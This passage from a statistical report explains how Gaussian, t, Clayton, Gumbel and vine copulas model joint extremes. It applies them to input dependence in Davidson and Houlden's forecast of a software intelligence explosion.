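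A correlation of 0.5 gives an η of 0.75. Making "extreme" ten times rarer for each input then divides the joint probability by about 22, compared with 100 for independent inputs and 10 for inputs with tail dependence. Between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the actual figure is 24 because L also shrinks slightly. Ledford and Tawn call η the coefficient of tail dependence, which is easy to confuse with λ. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012) also uses a rescaled version, 2η − 1, which equals ρ for a Gaussian copula.

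Very rapid progress may need more than two inputs to be favourable. Suppose three inputs have a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. All three are in their top 5% in 0.50% of runs, which is 40 times the 0.0125% expected if the inputs were independent.

With three or more inputs, a Gaussian copula can make one input likely to be extreme when two others are, even as the threshold for "extreme" rises without limit. Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2024), in *On asymptotic independence in higher dimensions*, give an example that covers the case where two inputs have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.85 with a third. If the first two both sit at some high threshold on the normal scale, the expected value of the third is about 6% above that threshold. Joint extremes of the first two still become rare relative to extremes of either one alone, but when they occur, the third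 input is usually extreme too. Das and Fasen-Hartmann call this striking because many people believe that a Gaussian copula does not allow joint extremes.

### Understated compared with what?

One way to answer this is to compare the Gaussian copula with another copula. If the other copula has a λ above zero, the Gaussian must give fewer joint extremes once the threshold is high enough, but that threshold may be higher than any the forecast uses. In the earlier scatter plot with the tidy corner, where λ is 0.1, the chance that B is extreme when A is extreme is 10% at both the 95th and 99th percentiles. The Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives 24% and 13% at those percentiles, and drops below 10% only at around the 99.5th.

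The tidy corner example has almost no rank correlation, so the comparison isn't like for like, but it does show that a positive λ doesn't guarantee more joint extremes where a forecaster needs them. Even among copulas with the same Kendall's tau, some put more runs in the top-right corner than the Gaussian does, and others put fewer.

The copula can also be checked against the forecaster's considered judgement. Most inputs to AI forecasts are fixed but unknown, so there is no long-run frequency of joint extremes to check it against instead. Suppose she learns that one input is in the top 5% of her distribution for it. If she would then give the other a 24% chance of being in its top 5%, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 fits her view at that point. The copula understates the joint extreme if she would say 40%, and overstates it if she would say 15%. Knowing that λ is zero doesn't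 help her choose among these answers.

### The case for using it

The Gaussian copula needs only one number per pair of inputs. A model with eight inputs therefore needs 28 numbers, but one with 33, like the AI Futures Model, needs 528. The modeller can mix positive, negative and zero correlations freely as long as they are consistent with one another. For example, Vose Software explains that if A rises strongly with B, and B with C, then A and C can't have a strong negative correlation.

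A Gaussian copula could also plausibly arise from many small influences on the inputs. Suppose each input, on some suitable scale, is the sum of many such influences, some of them common to several inputs. Sums of many small independent effects are roughly normal, by the central limit theorem, so the inputs will be roughly jointly normal on that scale. Vose Software mentions management competence, team efficiency and the quality of early planning as factors that affect all the tasks of a project. The supply of skilled researchers or the reliability of chip production might similarly affect several inputs to an AI forecast.

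De Carvalho and Ramos write that joint extremes often fade in the limit in real data, and that statisticians were slow to see that the classical models of joint extremes could not handle this.

### The case against

The argument from many small causes fails if one shared cause is large, such as an error in the historical record behind several estimates. A forecaster concerned about such an error would do better to model it as a separate uncertain quantity than to rely on a correlation coefficient to account for it. The central limit theorem also gives a less accurate approximation in the far tails of a distribution, where the forecaster most needs it, than in the middle.

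A more practical objection is that a Gaussian copula uses one number to set the dependence between each pair of inputs everywhere, so a forecaster can't make joint extremes more likely without also strengthening the dependence in the middle of the distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, the inputs fall on the same side of their medians two-thirds of the time. A forecaster who is happy with that but wants the 24% in the table to be 40% has to raise the correlation to about 0.71. The inputs then fall on the same side of their medians three-quarters of the time, and Kendall's tau rises from a third to a half.

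The Gaussian copula also treats opposite corners alike. If both inputs are in their top 5% in 1.22% of runs, they are also both in their bottom 5% in 1.22% of runs. A forecaster might have good reason to think that very fast progress would require several things to go well together, for some common reason, but that any one of a dozen unrelated bottlenecks could make progress very slow. She would then want strong dependence in the fast corner and weak dependence in the slow one, which no value of ρ can provide.

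Vose Software recommends rank correlation only for dependencies that have a small effect on the results. To check this, it suggests running the simulation once with the chosen coefficient and once with zero, and using a more precise method if the results differ substantially. In the example of two inputs multiplied together, a correlation of 0.5 more than doubled the chance of a thousandfold excess, so by this check a forecaster who cares about outcomes that extreme would need a more precise method.

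## What do the t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas assume instead?

The usual alternatives to the Gaussian copula are the t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas. The t copula makes joint extremes more common than the Gaussian does in every corner of the scatter plot. The Clayton copula concentrates them where both inputs are low, and the Gumbel copula where both are high. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) lists all four as ways to link the stages of a workflow in which AI takes over some of the steps. Even with the same rank correlation, they can differ several-fold in how often they make two inputs extreme together.

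### The t copula and its shared scale

The t copula starts from the same correlated normal values as the Gaussian, then divides all the values in a draw by one random number. Haugh, in *Introduction to Copulas*, gives the steps:

1. Draw a normal value for each input, with the chosen correlations.
2. Draw one number, ξ, from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. If ν is a whole number, this is the sum of ν squared standard normal values, independent of each other and of those in step 1.
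3. Divide every value from step 1 by √(ξ/ν).
4. Convert each result to its percentile in the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal.

For two inputs, the formula is

C(u, v) = t_{ν,ρ}(t_ν⁻¹(u), t_ν⁻¹(v))

where t_ν⁻¹ turns a percentile into a value of the t distribution, and t_{ν,ρ} is the joint distribution function of the two divided values.

Suppose ν is 4 and the normal values are 1.3 and 0.8, which are the 90th and 79th percentiles under a Gaussian copula. The t copula divides both values by √(ξ/ν). If ξ is 1, the divisor is 0.5 and the values become 2.6 and 1.6, the 97th and 91st percentiles of the t distribution. If ξ is 9, the divisor is 1.5 and the two inputs land at their 78th and 69th percentiles. About 9% of draws have a divisor below 0.5, and in those draws every input tends to be further from its median than it would be under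 a Gaussian copula.

The parameter ν controls how much the divisor varies. The divisor varies widely when ν is small, but when ν is large it is nearly always close to 1, so the copula is close to the Gaussian. The correlation ρ plays the same role as in the Gaussian copula and has the same relationship to Kendall's tau, τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. A ρ of 0.5 therefore gives a tau of one third whatever ν is. Haugh notes that the corresponding formula for Spearman's rho holds only for the Gaussian.

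Ruppert gives the tail dependence coefficient, which is the same at the top and the bottom:

λ = 2 × t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

Here t_{ν+1} is the distribution function of a single t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. When ρ = 0.5, λ is 0.5 for ν = 1, 0.25 for ν = 4, and about 0.007 for ν = 25.

The coefficient is positive because both inputs share the same divisor. An input can reach an extreme value if its own normal value is extreme or if the divisor is very small. As the threshold rises, the chance of an extreme normal value shrinks much faster than the chance of a small enough divisor. Values beyond a high threshold therefore almost always involve a small divisor, which makes the other input more likely to be extreme too.

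A small divisor enlarges both values without changing their signs, so it also makes opposite extremes more common. With a ρ of 0.5 and a ν of 4, A is in its top 5% while B is in its bottom 5% in 0.13% of draws, compared with 0.006% under the Gaussian copula and 0.25% under independence. For the top and bottom 1%, the t copula gives 0.016%, more than the 0.01% under independence. The tail dependence coefficient is 0.012 for opposite extremes and 0.25 for matching ones.

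The inputs stay dependent even when ρ is zero. With a ν of 4, λ is then about 0.08. Both inputs are in their top 5% in 0.64% of draws, about two and a half times as often as under independence, and the other three corners have the same probability. A modeller who uses a t copula for a whole set of inputs therefore can't make any two of them independent.

In finance, the divisor can represent how turbulent markets are on a given day. For inputs that are fixed but unknown, it can represent a forecaster's doubt about her margins of error. If all her ranges might be too narrow by the same unknown factor, learning that one input is far outside its range should make her expect bigger surprises in the others, in either direction.

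Where data exist, we can test whether one scale works for every variable. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *The Joint Distribution of Stock Returns Is Not Elliptical*, did this with a large set of daily US and Japanese stock returns. The t copula was a good approximation for strongly correlated pairs of stocks, but its errors became systematic as the correlation fell. They concluded that the data ruled out all elliptical models, including the Gaussian and the t.

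*The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) presents two more flexible versions of the t copula. The skewed t copula allows the strength of dependence to differ between the top and bottom corners, and the grouped t copula allows different groups of inputs to have different degrees of freedom.

### The Clayton copula

For two inputs, the Clayton copula is

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

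The parameter θ sets the strength of the dependence. The inputs approach independence as θ falls toward zero and perfect positive dependence as θ grows without limit. Kendall's tau is θ/(θ + 2), so θ = 1 gives a tau of one third. The copula formula also works for negative values of θ down to −1, but Ruppert points out that it then gives some combinations of low values zero probability.

With θ equal to 1, the joint probabilities need only simple algebra. The chance that both inputs are in their bottom share p is

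C(p, p) = 1/(2/p − 1) = p/(2 − p)

For the bottom 5%, this is 0.05/1.95, or 2.56%. For the top share p, the formula 1 − 2q + C(q, q) from earlier, with q = 1 − p, simplifies to

2p²/(1 + p)

This probability is 0.48% for the top 5% and 0.020% for the top 1%. Independence would give p², so this copula never more than doubles the chance that both inputs fall in the top p, however small p is.

Dividing each expression by p and letting p approach zero gives a lower coefficient of 1/2 and an upper coefficient of zero. For other positive values of θ, the lower coefficient is 2^(−1/θ) and the upper one is still zero.

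To sample from a Clayton copula with positive θ, the computer draws one shared number, V, from a gamma distribution with shape 1/θ and scale 1. It then draws a separate number E for each input from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and calculates each input's percentile as

(1 + E/V)^(−1/θ)

If θ is 1, V is also exponential and an input's percentile is V/(V + E). Suppose E is 1 for one input and 0.7 for the other. With a V of 0.1, the inputs are at their 9th and 12.5th percentiles. With a V of 2, they are at their 67th and 74th. A V close to zero puts both inputs near the bottom of their ranges, but to reach the very top, an input usually needs a small E as well as a large V, and E is drawn separately for each input.

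The Clayton copula therefore suits cases where one shared cause can push both inputs very low, but very high values mostly have separate causes. If a modeller keeps only the draws in which both inputs fall below some percentile, such as the tenth, and recalculates the percentiles within that group, the group has exactly the same Clayton copula. With a Gaussian copula, the dependence would be weaker in that group than in the full set, and weaker still with a lower cutoff.

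### The Gumbel copula

The Gumbel copula for two inputs is

C(u, v) = exp(−((−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ)^(1/θ))

The Gumbel copula has a parameter θ of at least 1. The inputs are independent when θ is 1 and approach perfect positive dependence as θ increases. Kendall's tau is 1 − 1/θ, so a θ of 1.5 gives a tau of one third. The copula can represent negative dependence only if the modeller reverses one of the inputs.

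When both percentiles are equal, the formula reduces to a power:

C(q, q) = q^(2^(1/θ))

With a θ of 1.5, the exponent is 1.587. At the 95th percentile this gives 0.9218, and the chance that both inputs are in their top 5% is 1 − 1.90 + 0.9218, or 2.18%. The same calculation at the 99th percentile gives 0.417%. Close to q = 1, a power with exponent 1.587 falls by about 1.587 times as much as q does, so the joint probability is about (2 − 1.587) times the share above the threshold. The upper tail dependence coefficient is therefore

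λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ)

or 0.41 in this case.

The Gumbel copula's lower tail-dependence coefficient is zero, but low values of the two inputs still occur together more often than under independence. Both inputs are in their bottom 5% in 0.05^1.587 of draws, or 0.86%, compared with 0.25% under independence. Lowering the cutoff from 5% to 0.5% divides that probability by about 39, compared with 100 under independence and about 25 under a Gaussian copula with the same tau.

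The sampling method resembles the one for the Clayton copula. The computer draws a shared V and a separate exponential E for each input, and the percentile is

exp(−(E/V)^(1/θ))

For the Gumbel copula, V comes from a positive stable distribution with index 1/θ, whose upper tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite. Occasionally V is very large, which puts both inputs near the top of their ranges.

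The Gumbel copula is a natural choice for modeling maxima. If inputs A and B have a Gumbel copula, and we take the highest A and the highest B from a hundred independent draws of the pair, those two maxima also have a Gumbel copula with the same θ, even if they come from different draws. An engineer might therefore use one to model the strongest wind and the highest tide of each year.

Demarta and McNeil found that the Gumbel and Clayton copulas also approximate the extremes of a t distribution. If two variables have a joint t distribution, the copula of their maxima over many draws is close to a Gumbel. Among only the draws in which both variables lie below a very low threshold, the copula is close to a Clayton. These results apply only to the extremes and don't make either copula a good description of the whole range of draws, where the t copula has the same dependence among high values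 as among low ones.

### Turning a Clayton copula round

A modeller who wants the Clayton pattern at the high end can draw from an ordinary Clayton copula and replace each percentile u with 1 − u. Statisticians call the result the survival Clayton copula, and its formula is

Ĉ(u, v) = u + v − 1 + C(1 − u, 1 − v)

Reversing both inputs swaps the probabilities in the two corners. With θ equal to 1, both inputs are now in their top 5% in 2.56% of draws and both in their bottom 5% in 0.48%. Kendall's tau stays at one third because the reversal doesn't change which pairs of draws agree.

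The name comes from the study of lifetimes. Suppose the two pumps from earlier in the report fail at random times, at the same unknown rate, and an exponential distribution describes the engineer's uncertainty about that rate. Then their lifetimes have a survival Clayton copula with θ = 1. A very low rate makes both pumps last exceptionally long. A very short life is more often bad luck for one pump, because the exponential distribution gives extremely high failure rates almost no probability. A different distribution for the unknown rate would give a different copula.

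The modeller can also reverse just one of the inputs, which makes the rank correlation negative. Vose Software shows that the Clayton and Gumbel copulas each have four orientations, one for each corner of the square.

### The families compared at the same rank correlation

All the copulas in this table except independence have a Kendall's tau of one third.

| Copula | Both in top 10% | Both in top 5% | Both in top 1% | Both in bottom 5% | Upper λ | Lower λ |
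|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Clayton (θ = 1) | 1.8% | 0.48% | 0.020% | 2.56% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian (ρ = 0.5) | 3.2% | 1.22% | 0.129% | 1.22% | 0 | 0 |
| t (ρ = 0.5, ν = 4) | 3.8% | 1.69% | 0.29% | 1.69% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gumbel (θ = 1.5) | 4.6% | 2.18% | 0.417% | 0.86% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Survival Clayton (θ = 1) | 5.3% | 2.56% | 0.503% | 0.48% | 0.50 | 0 |

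The families are almost impossible to tell apart near the middle of the distribution. In every row except the first, the two inputs fall on the same side of their medians in about two-thirds of draws. Spearman's rho doesn't separate the families well either, at 0.483 for the Gaussian and 0.478 for the Clayton.

The copulas differ more as both inputs approach their highest values. The survival Clayton copula puts both inputs in their top 10% about three times as often as the ordinary Clayton does, in their top 5% more than five times as often, and in their top 1% about 25 times as often. The Gaussian lies between them. Switching from the Gaussian to the survival Clayton roughly doubles the chance that both inputs are in their top 5% and roughly quadruples the chance that both are in their top 1%. Switching from the Gaussian to the ordinary Clayton reduces the top-5% chance by about 60% and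 the top-1% chance by about 85%.

λ is again a poor guide at these percentiles. If one input is in its top 5%, the chance that the other is too is 34% with the t copula and 24% with the Gaussian, a smaller gap than their λ values of 0.25 and zero suggest. The survival Clayton copula has already almost reached its limit of 50%, with a chance of 51%.

Published comparisons often show the same thing in scatter plots. Haugh plots 5,000 draws each from a Gaussian and a Gumbel copula, with standard normal marginals and a correlation of about 0.7, and notes that large joint moves are much more likely with the Gumbel. *Quantitative Risk Management* (Embrechts, Frey and colleagues, 2020) plots four copulas side by side: a Gaussian with a correlation of 0.7, a Gumbel with a θ of 2, a Clayton with a θ of 2.2 and a t with a correlation of 0.71. Their values of Kendall's tau range from 0.49 to 0.52, so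 a small part of the difference between the plots comes from the strength of the dependence.

### Fast progress at the high end or the low end

The Clayton and Gumbel copulas treat high and low values differently, so their effect on a forecast depends on how the modeller defines the inputs. Suppose the inputs are the growth rates of computing power and software efficiency, so high values mean fast progress. With a Clayton copula and a θ of 1, both growth rates are in their fastest 5% in 0.48% of runs, compared with 1.22% under the Gaussian copula.

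Another forecaster might describe the same two trends by their doubling times, which puts fast progress at the low end of both inputs. With the same Clayton copula and the same θ, both trends are then in their fastest 5% in 2.56% of runs, more than double the Gaussian figure. The two forecasters can agree on the marginal distribution of each trend and on a Kendall's tau of one third, and can describe their dependence assumption in the same words. But their forecasts differ by a factor of more than five in how often both trends are in their fastest 5%, and by a factor of 25 for the fastest 1%.

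The Gumbel copula has the opposite effect to the Clayton and is less sensitive to whether the inputs are growth rates or doubling times. Both trends are in their fastest 5% in 2.18% of runs if the inputs are growth rates and in 0.86% if they are doubling times. The Gaussian and t copulas give the same answer either way, because they make joint extremes equally likely at the high and low ends.

Many AI forecasts combine inputs whose high values imply fast progress with inputs whose low values do. Suppose A measures the returns to software research and B is a doubling time. A survival Clayton copula applied directly to A and B would make high returns tend to occur with long doubling times, and the clustering would be strongest in the corner where A implies fast progress and B implies slow progress. This would happen even if the forecaster meant to make joint fast progress more likely.

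A simple way to avoid the mistake is to draw percentiles of speed from the copula instead of percentiles of the inputs. A draw of 0.95 then always means "faster than 95% of the values I consider possible". The computer converts it to the 95th percentile of an input where higher values mean faster progress, but to the 5th percentile of a doubling time. With this convention, a Gumbel or survival Clayton copula always clusters fast values, and an ordinary Clayton always clusters slow ones.

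### More than two inputs

With more inputs, the t copula uses a matrix of correlations, like the Gaussian, and one ν for all the inputs. The gap between the two copulas widens as the number of inputs grows. Suppose five stocks have a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. With a Gaussian copula, all five have one of their worst 1% of days together on 0.0075% of days, or about once in 53 years of 250 trading days. With a t copula and a ν of 4, this happens on 0.057% of days, or about once in seven years, which is 7.7 times as often. For two of the stocks, the t copula makes the joint event only 2.2 times as common.

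The ratio grows because a single small divisor affects all five stocks at once. With a Gaussian copula, only correlation makes each additional stock more likely to be extreme when the others are. The same percentages apply to the chance that five inputs of an AI forecast all fall in their fastest 1%. In 10,000 runs, this would happen less than once on average with the Gaussian copula and about six times with the t.

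The Clayton and Gumbel copulas also extend to any number of inputs. For d inputs, the Clayton formula becomes

C(u₁, …, u_d) = (u₁^(−θ) + … + u_d^(−θ) − d + 1)^(−1/θ)

The formula still has only one parameter, θ, and all the inputs enter it in the same way. To find the copula of any two inputs, we leave the others unrestricted by setting their percentiles to 1. Their d − 2 terms then each equal 1, which turns the −d + 1 at the end into −1 and leaves the two-input Clayton formula with the same θ. Every pair therefore has the same Kendall's tau and the same tail dependence. This is also true of the one-parameter Gumbel copula.

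Using a single θ for every pair is a severe restriction for a model with varied inputs. Davidson, for example, used a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of investment and medium correlations elsewhere, which no single θ could reproduce. If the modeller sets θ high enough for the strongest link, inputs with no plausible connection will also tend to be extreme together. Ruppert considers copulas of this type most useful for two inputs, or where all the pairs should have similar dependence. Embrechts and colleagues mention extensions with more parameters, but these still have fewer parameters than pairs.

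The restriction also makes joint extremes much more frequent than they are with a Gaussian copula. With five inputs and a tau of one third for every pair, all five are in their top 1% in 0.20% of draws with a survival Clayton copula and in 0.25% with a Gumbel, about 27 and 34 times the Gaussian figure. With two inputs the order was reversed, and the survival Clayton gave more joint extremes than the Gumbel. Comparing copulas on pairs of inputs is therefore not a reliable guide to a forecast that needs several inputs to be fast together.

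### Vine copulas

A vine copula gives each pair of inputs its own copula by building the joint distribution out of two-input pieces. With three inputs, the modeller chooses a copula for A and B and another for B and C. The remaining piece is a copula for A and C given B, which describes any dependence between A and C that their links to B don't explain. The density of the three percentiles is the product of the pieces:

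c(a, b, c) = c_AB(a, b) × c_BC(b, c) × c_AC|B(a given b, c given b)

In the last term, "a given b" is the percentile of A within the values it can take once B is known.

The pair copulas in a vine can come from different families. A modeller could use a survival Clayton copula for A and B, a Gaussian for B and C, and independence for A and C given B. To sample from this vine, the computer draws a percentile for B, then uses the first copula to draw A given B and the second to draw C given B.

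Two inputs can be strongly dependent in the tails even when a model treats them as independent given a third input. Suppose A and B have a survival Clayton copula with θ equal to 1, B and C have the same copula, and the conditional copula of A and C given B is independence. Then A and C are both in their top 5% in 1.75% of draws, which is seven times as often as if they were independent and more often than under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. All three inputs are in their top 5% in 1.5% of draws.

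A vine's flexibility requires more judgements. A vine has as many pieces as a Gaussian copula has correlations, but each piece needs a family and an orientation as well as a parameter. Most of the pieces describe dependence between two inputs given one or more others, which is harder to think about than dependence between two inputs alone. Modellers usually also assume that the copula of A and C given B is the same for every value of B, which may not be true.

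A modeller can reduce the work by specifying only the direct links and setting all the conditional copulas to independence. Eight inputs then need seven copulas instead of 28, and 33 need 32 instead of 528. The choice of which inputs to link directly matters because all other dependence has to pass through those links.

The tail behaviour of a vine is also harder to calculate than that of the other copulas, since a vine usually has an explicit density but no simple formula for C. Partly for this reason, Li and Wu (2011), in *Extremal Dependence of Copulas*, developed a method that uses only the density. A forecaster who only needs the joint exceedance probability at a stated percentile can estimate it by drawing a large sample from the vine and counting the joint exceedances.

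## How much does the choice change a forecast of rapid progress?

For fairly likely outcomes, the sign and strength of the dependence matter much more than the copula family. The family matters for very unlikely outcomes, in which two or more inputs are near the ends of their ranges. The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is simple enough to show this, since it has four inputs and a rule that a reader can work through by hand.

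### The four inputs

The model starts when AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant from then on, so all further progress comes from better software, which includes algorithms, training data and the methods for using a trained model. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. If this feedback makes progress accelerate, there is a software intelligence explosion.

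| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour parameter, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limits has a uniform distribution. The other three inputs are log-uniform, meaning that intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. For example, a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. No draw falls outside its input's range.

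The initial speed-up is how many times faster software progress is just after full automation than it was in 2020–2024. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers were 10, 21 and 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. The AI 2027 forecasters' analysis of separate sources of speed-up gave 5 for a superhuman coder, a system somewhat less capable than full automation requires. To be conservative, Davidson and Houlden centred their wide range on 8, toward the low end of these estimates.

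The returns, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and made five adjustments, which took it up to 4 and then down to 1.2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that earlier estimates for several fields of AI imply a substantial probability that r is above 1, but that the data behind them are weak.

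The third input is the amount of progress still possible before software reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden measure it in years of progress at recent rates, where a year equals about one order of magnitude of effective compute. They call their estimate especially uncertain, and Davidson later conceded that their range was probably too narrow.

The last input, p, accounts for the diminishing returns to more researchers working at the same time. At its median of 0.3, instantly doubling research labour makes software progress 23% faster.

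### Working through the median case

After each doubling of software, the model updates two numbers:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings between the starting point and the limit)

While r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. As software approaches its limits, r falls in equal steps to zero. Once r drops below 1, doublings start to take longer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a similar growth law without the limit.

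Davidson and Houlden assume software had recently been doubling every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 0.375 months, or about 11 days. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, the exponent is −0.05, so the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first.

They also assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from computing power. Matching three years of overall progress with software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. If every doubling took 11 days, all 24 would take about nine months.

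The actual time depends on how quickly r falls, which in turn depends on how many doublings there are in the 11 years to the limit. Davidson and Houlden convert years to doublings at four a year. If these are doublings of software, the limit is 44 doublings away, r drops below 1 after eight of them, and the 24 doublings take about 10 months.

Their published results can't rest on that reading, however. Ten years of overall progress requires 80 doublings of software, and even the most distant limit, 16 years, would allow only 64 at four a year. The four doublings are of effective compute, and elsewhere Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software. On that basis the limit is 88 doublings away. The doubling time falls from 11 days to less than nine, r drops below 1 after the fifteenth doubling, and three years of progress takes about seven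 months instead of 10. The median run makes about 4.4 years of progress in its first year.

These four runs use the same arithmetic to show how the speed-up and the returns combine, with p set to 0.3 and the limit 88 doublings away.

| Initial speed-up | Returns, r | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 2.08 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 11 (the limit) |

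Raising the speed-up to its maximum adds about two years. Raising the returns to their maximum lets the run reach the limit, because each early doubling then makes the next about 14% shorter.

### Results of the full simulation

Davidson and Houlden drew the four inputs at random many times. They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure of the results.

| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
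|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

In the comments on the online version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader reran the model with some restrictions removed to find out where these numbers came from. Without any limit on software, the chance of ten years of progress within a year was roughly 60%. With r set to 3.6 and the limits restored, the chance was again about 60%, which matches the probability that the limits are more than ten years of progress away. With both inputs random but r constant until software reached its limit, the chance was 33%, close to the product of the two earlier chances, 36%.

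Because r declines on the way, the reader suggested that a run needs some margin on both inputs, perhaps an r above 1.5 and limits more than 11 years away. These have probabilities of 40% and 50%, and multiplying them gives 20%, close to the published 18%. Davidson agreed with this account but thought the margins might need to be larger.

The multiplication is valid only if the two inputs are independent, so the 18% depends on that assumption as well as on the ranges.

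### Why Davidson and Houlden drew r and p independently

The returns and the parallel-labour parameter share some ingredients. Davidson and Houlden build both from three deeper quantities: λ, which measures how much researchers get in each other's way; α, the importance of research labour relative to computing power; and β, which measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The definitions are

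p = λ × α and r = λ × α / β

In an appendix, they raise the objection that β and the product λα are more fundamental than r, so a modeller should draw those two independently and calculate r from them. A run with a high p would then tend to have a high r. Drawing r and p independently makes β depend on p instead. With their ranges, the correlation between the logarithms of β and p is about 0.53.

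They reply that the best evidence is about r itself, which they can estimate by comparing the growth of research output with the growth of research effort. Suppose the evidence shows that r is 2. If λα then turns out to be high, β must also be high for r to equal 2. This is a sound reason to draw r directly, and it shows that the link between β and p is deliberate. It doesn't fully establish that r and p are independent, because evidence about r could also carry information about λα.

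Linking r and p would have an unusual effect, because raising p can speed up or slow down progress, depending on r. When r is 2, raising p from 0.15 to 0.6 makes the second doubling 19% shorter than the first instead of 5% shorter. When r is 0.6, the same change makes the second doubling 32% longer than the first instead of 7% longer. A positive correlation would therefore strengthen the acceleration in runs that speed up and reduce the slowdown in runs that slow down.

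Davidson and Houlden add that their uncertainty about the results comes much more from the parameter values than from the sampling procedure. They present this as a judgement and do not report a test of it.

The paper states that r and p were drawn independently, but it doesn't state how the draws of the speed-up and the limits relate to the other inputs. Checking the public code would settle this. The reader's reruns suggest that returns and limits are independent. The chance that r starts above 1 is 58%, and the chance that the limits are more than ten years away is 60%. Both conditions would hold 35% of the time if the draws were independent, and 43% of the time if they came from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. The reader's reruns gave 33%, which is much closer to the figure for independent draws.

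Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the model with correlated inputs. Independent draws remain common in newer work. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws all its inputs independently, though the two ratios it calculates are dependent because they share an input.

### Links between the estimates

Davidson and Houlden's estimates give reasons to doubt that the inputs are independent. The last of their five adjustments lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expected returns to have worsened by the time AI automates research. They calculated the size of this reduction by assuming that software was about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits. The same calculation gives an r of about 0.85 if the limits are only 6 orders of magnitude away, and about 1.4 if they are 16 orders of magnitude away. A run that draws distant limits should therefore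 tend to draw a high r too, and both make rapid progress more likely.

The speed-up and p are connected in a similar way. Davidson and Houlden used an economic model as one guide to the speed-up. The model takes α and λ as inputs, and p is their product. With the median values of α and λ, the model gives a speed-up of 15. Higher values of either would raise both the speed-up and p.

It is harder to tell whether the link between the speed-up and the returns is positive or negative. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation speeds up software progress when r is below 1. The feedback loop's contribution is proportional to 1/(1 − r), so raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles it. This suggests a positive link, although the calculator allows computing power to keep growing, so its speed-up isn't the same quantity as the one in the 2025 model. The link could be negative if, for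 instance, earlier AI systems had already found the easiest improvements.

### Replacing independence

Two simplified events show how these links could change the forecast. The calculations use Davidson and Houlden's marginal distributions but are not results from their simulation.

The first event is that a run meets the reader's rule for ten years of progress within a year, which requires an r above 1.5 and limits more than 11 years away. The second is that the speed-up and r are both in the top quarter of their ranges, which means a speed-up above 16 and an r above about 2.08. A run exactly at both thresholds, with the other two inputs at their medians, takes about 13 months to make ten years of progress, so the second event reasonably represents very rapid progress. The last column uses a much stricter version of the second event.

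| Dependence between the two inputs | r above 1.5, limits beyond 11 years | Speed-up and r both in top quarter | Speed-up and r both in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = −0.5 | 12% | 1.8% | 0.000015% |
| Independence | 20% | 6.25% | 0.01% |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 27% | 10.0% | 0.020% |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 28% | 12.0% | 0.129% |
| t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 28% | 12.4% | 0.29% |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 28% | 13.3% | 0.417% |
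| Survival Clayton, θ = 1 | 28% | 14.3% | 0.503% |

The last five rows all have a Kendall's tau of one third, and their values in the first column differ by about one percentage point. Changing the Gaussian correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 12% to 28%. A forecaster who is unsure whether the correlation is positive or negative would therefore gain far more by thinking about that than by comparing copulas.

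The choice of copula family matters more for the second event than for the first, but still less than the sign of the correlation. The survival Clayton copula gives a probability of 14.3%, about 1.4 times the ordinary Clayton's 10.0%. Reversing the sign of the Gaussian correlation changes the probability almost sevenfold, from 1.8% to 12.0%.

Another way to judge the effect of the copula family is to find the Gaussian correlation that gives the same probability. A Gaussian copula matches the ordinary Clayton's 10.0% at a correlation of about 0.34 and the survival Clayton's 14.3% at about 0.65. Few forecasters could justify an estimate of the correlation between these inputs to within 0.15 either way. For an event like this one, uncertainty about the strength of the dependence can therefore change the probability at least as much as the choice of family can.

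The choice of copula family matters more with a third input. If the distance to the limits also has to be in its top quarter, above 13.5 years, the probability is 1.6% under independence and 7.3% with a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. With the same Kendall's tau for every pair, an ordinary Clayton copula gives 5% and a survival Clayton gives 10%.

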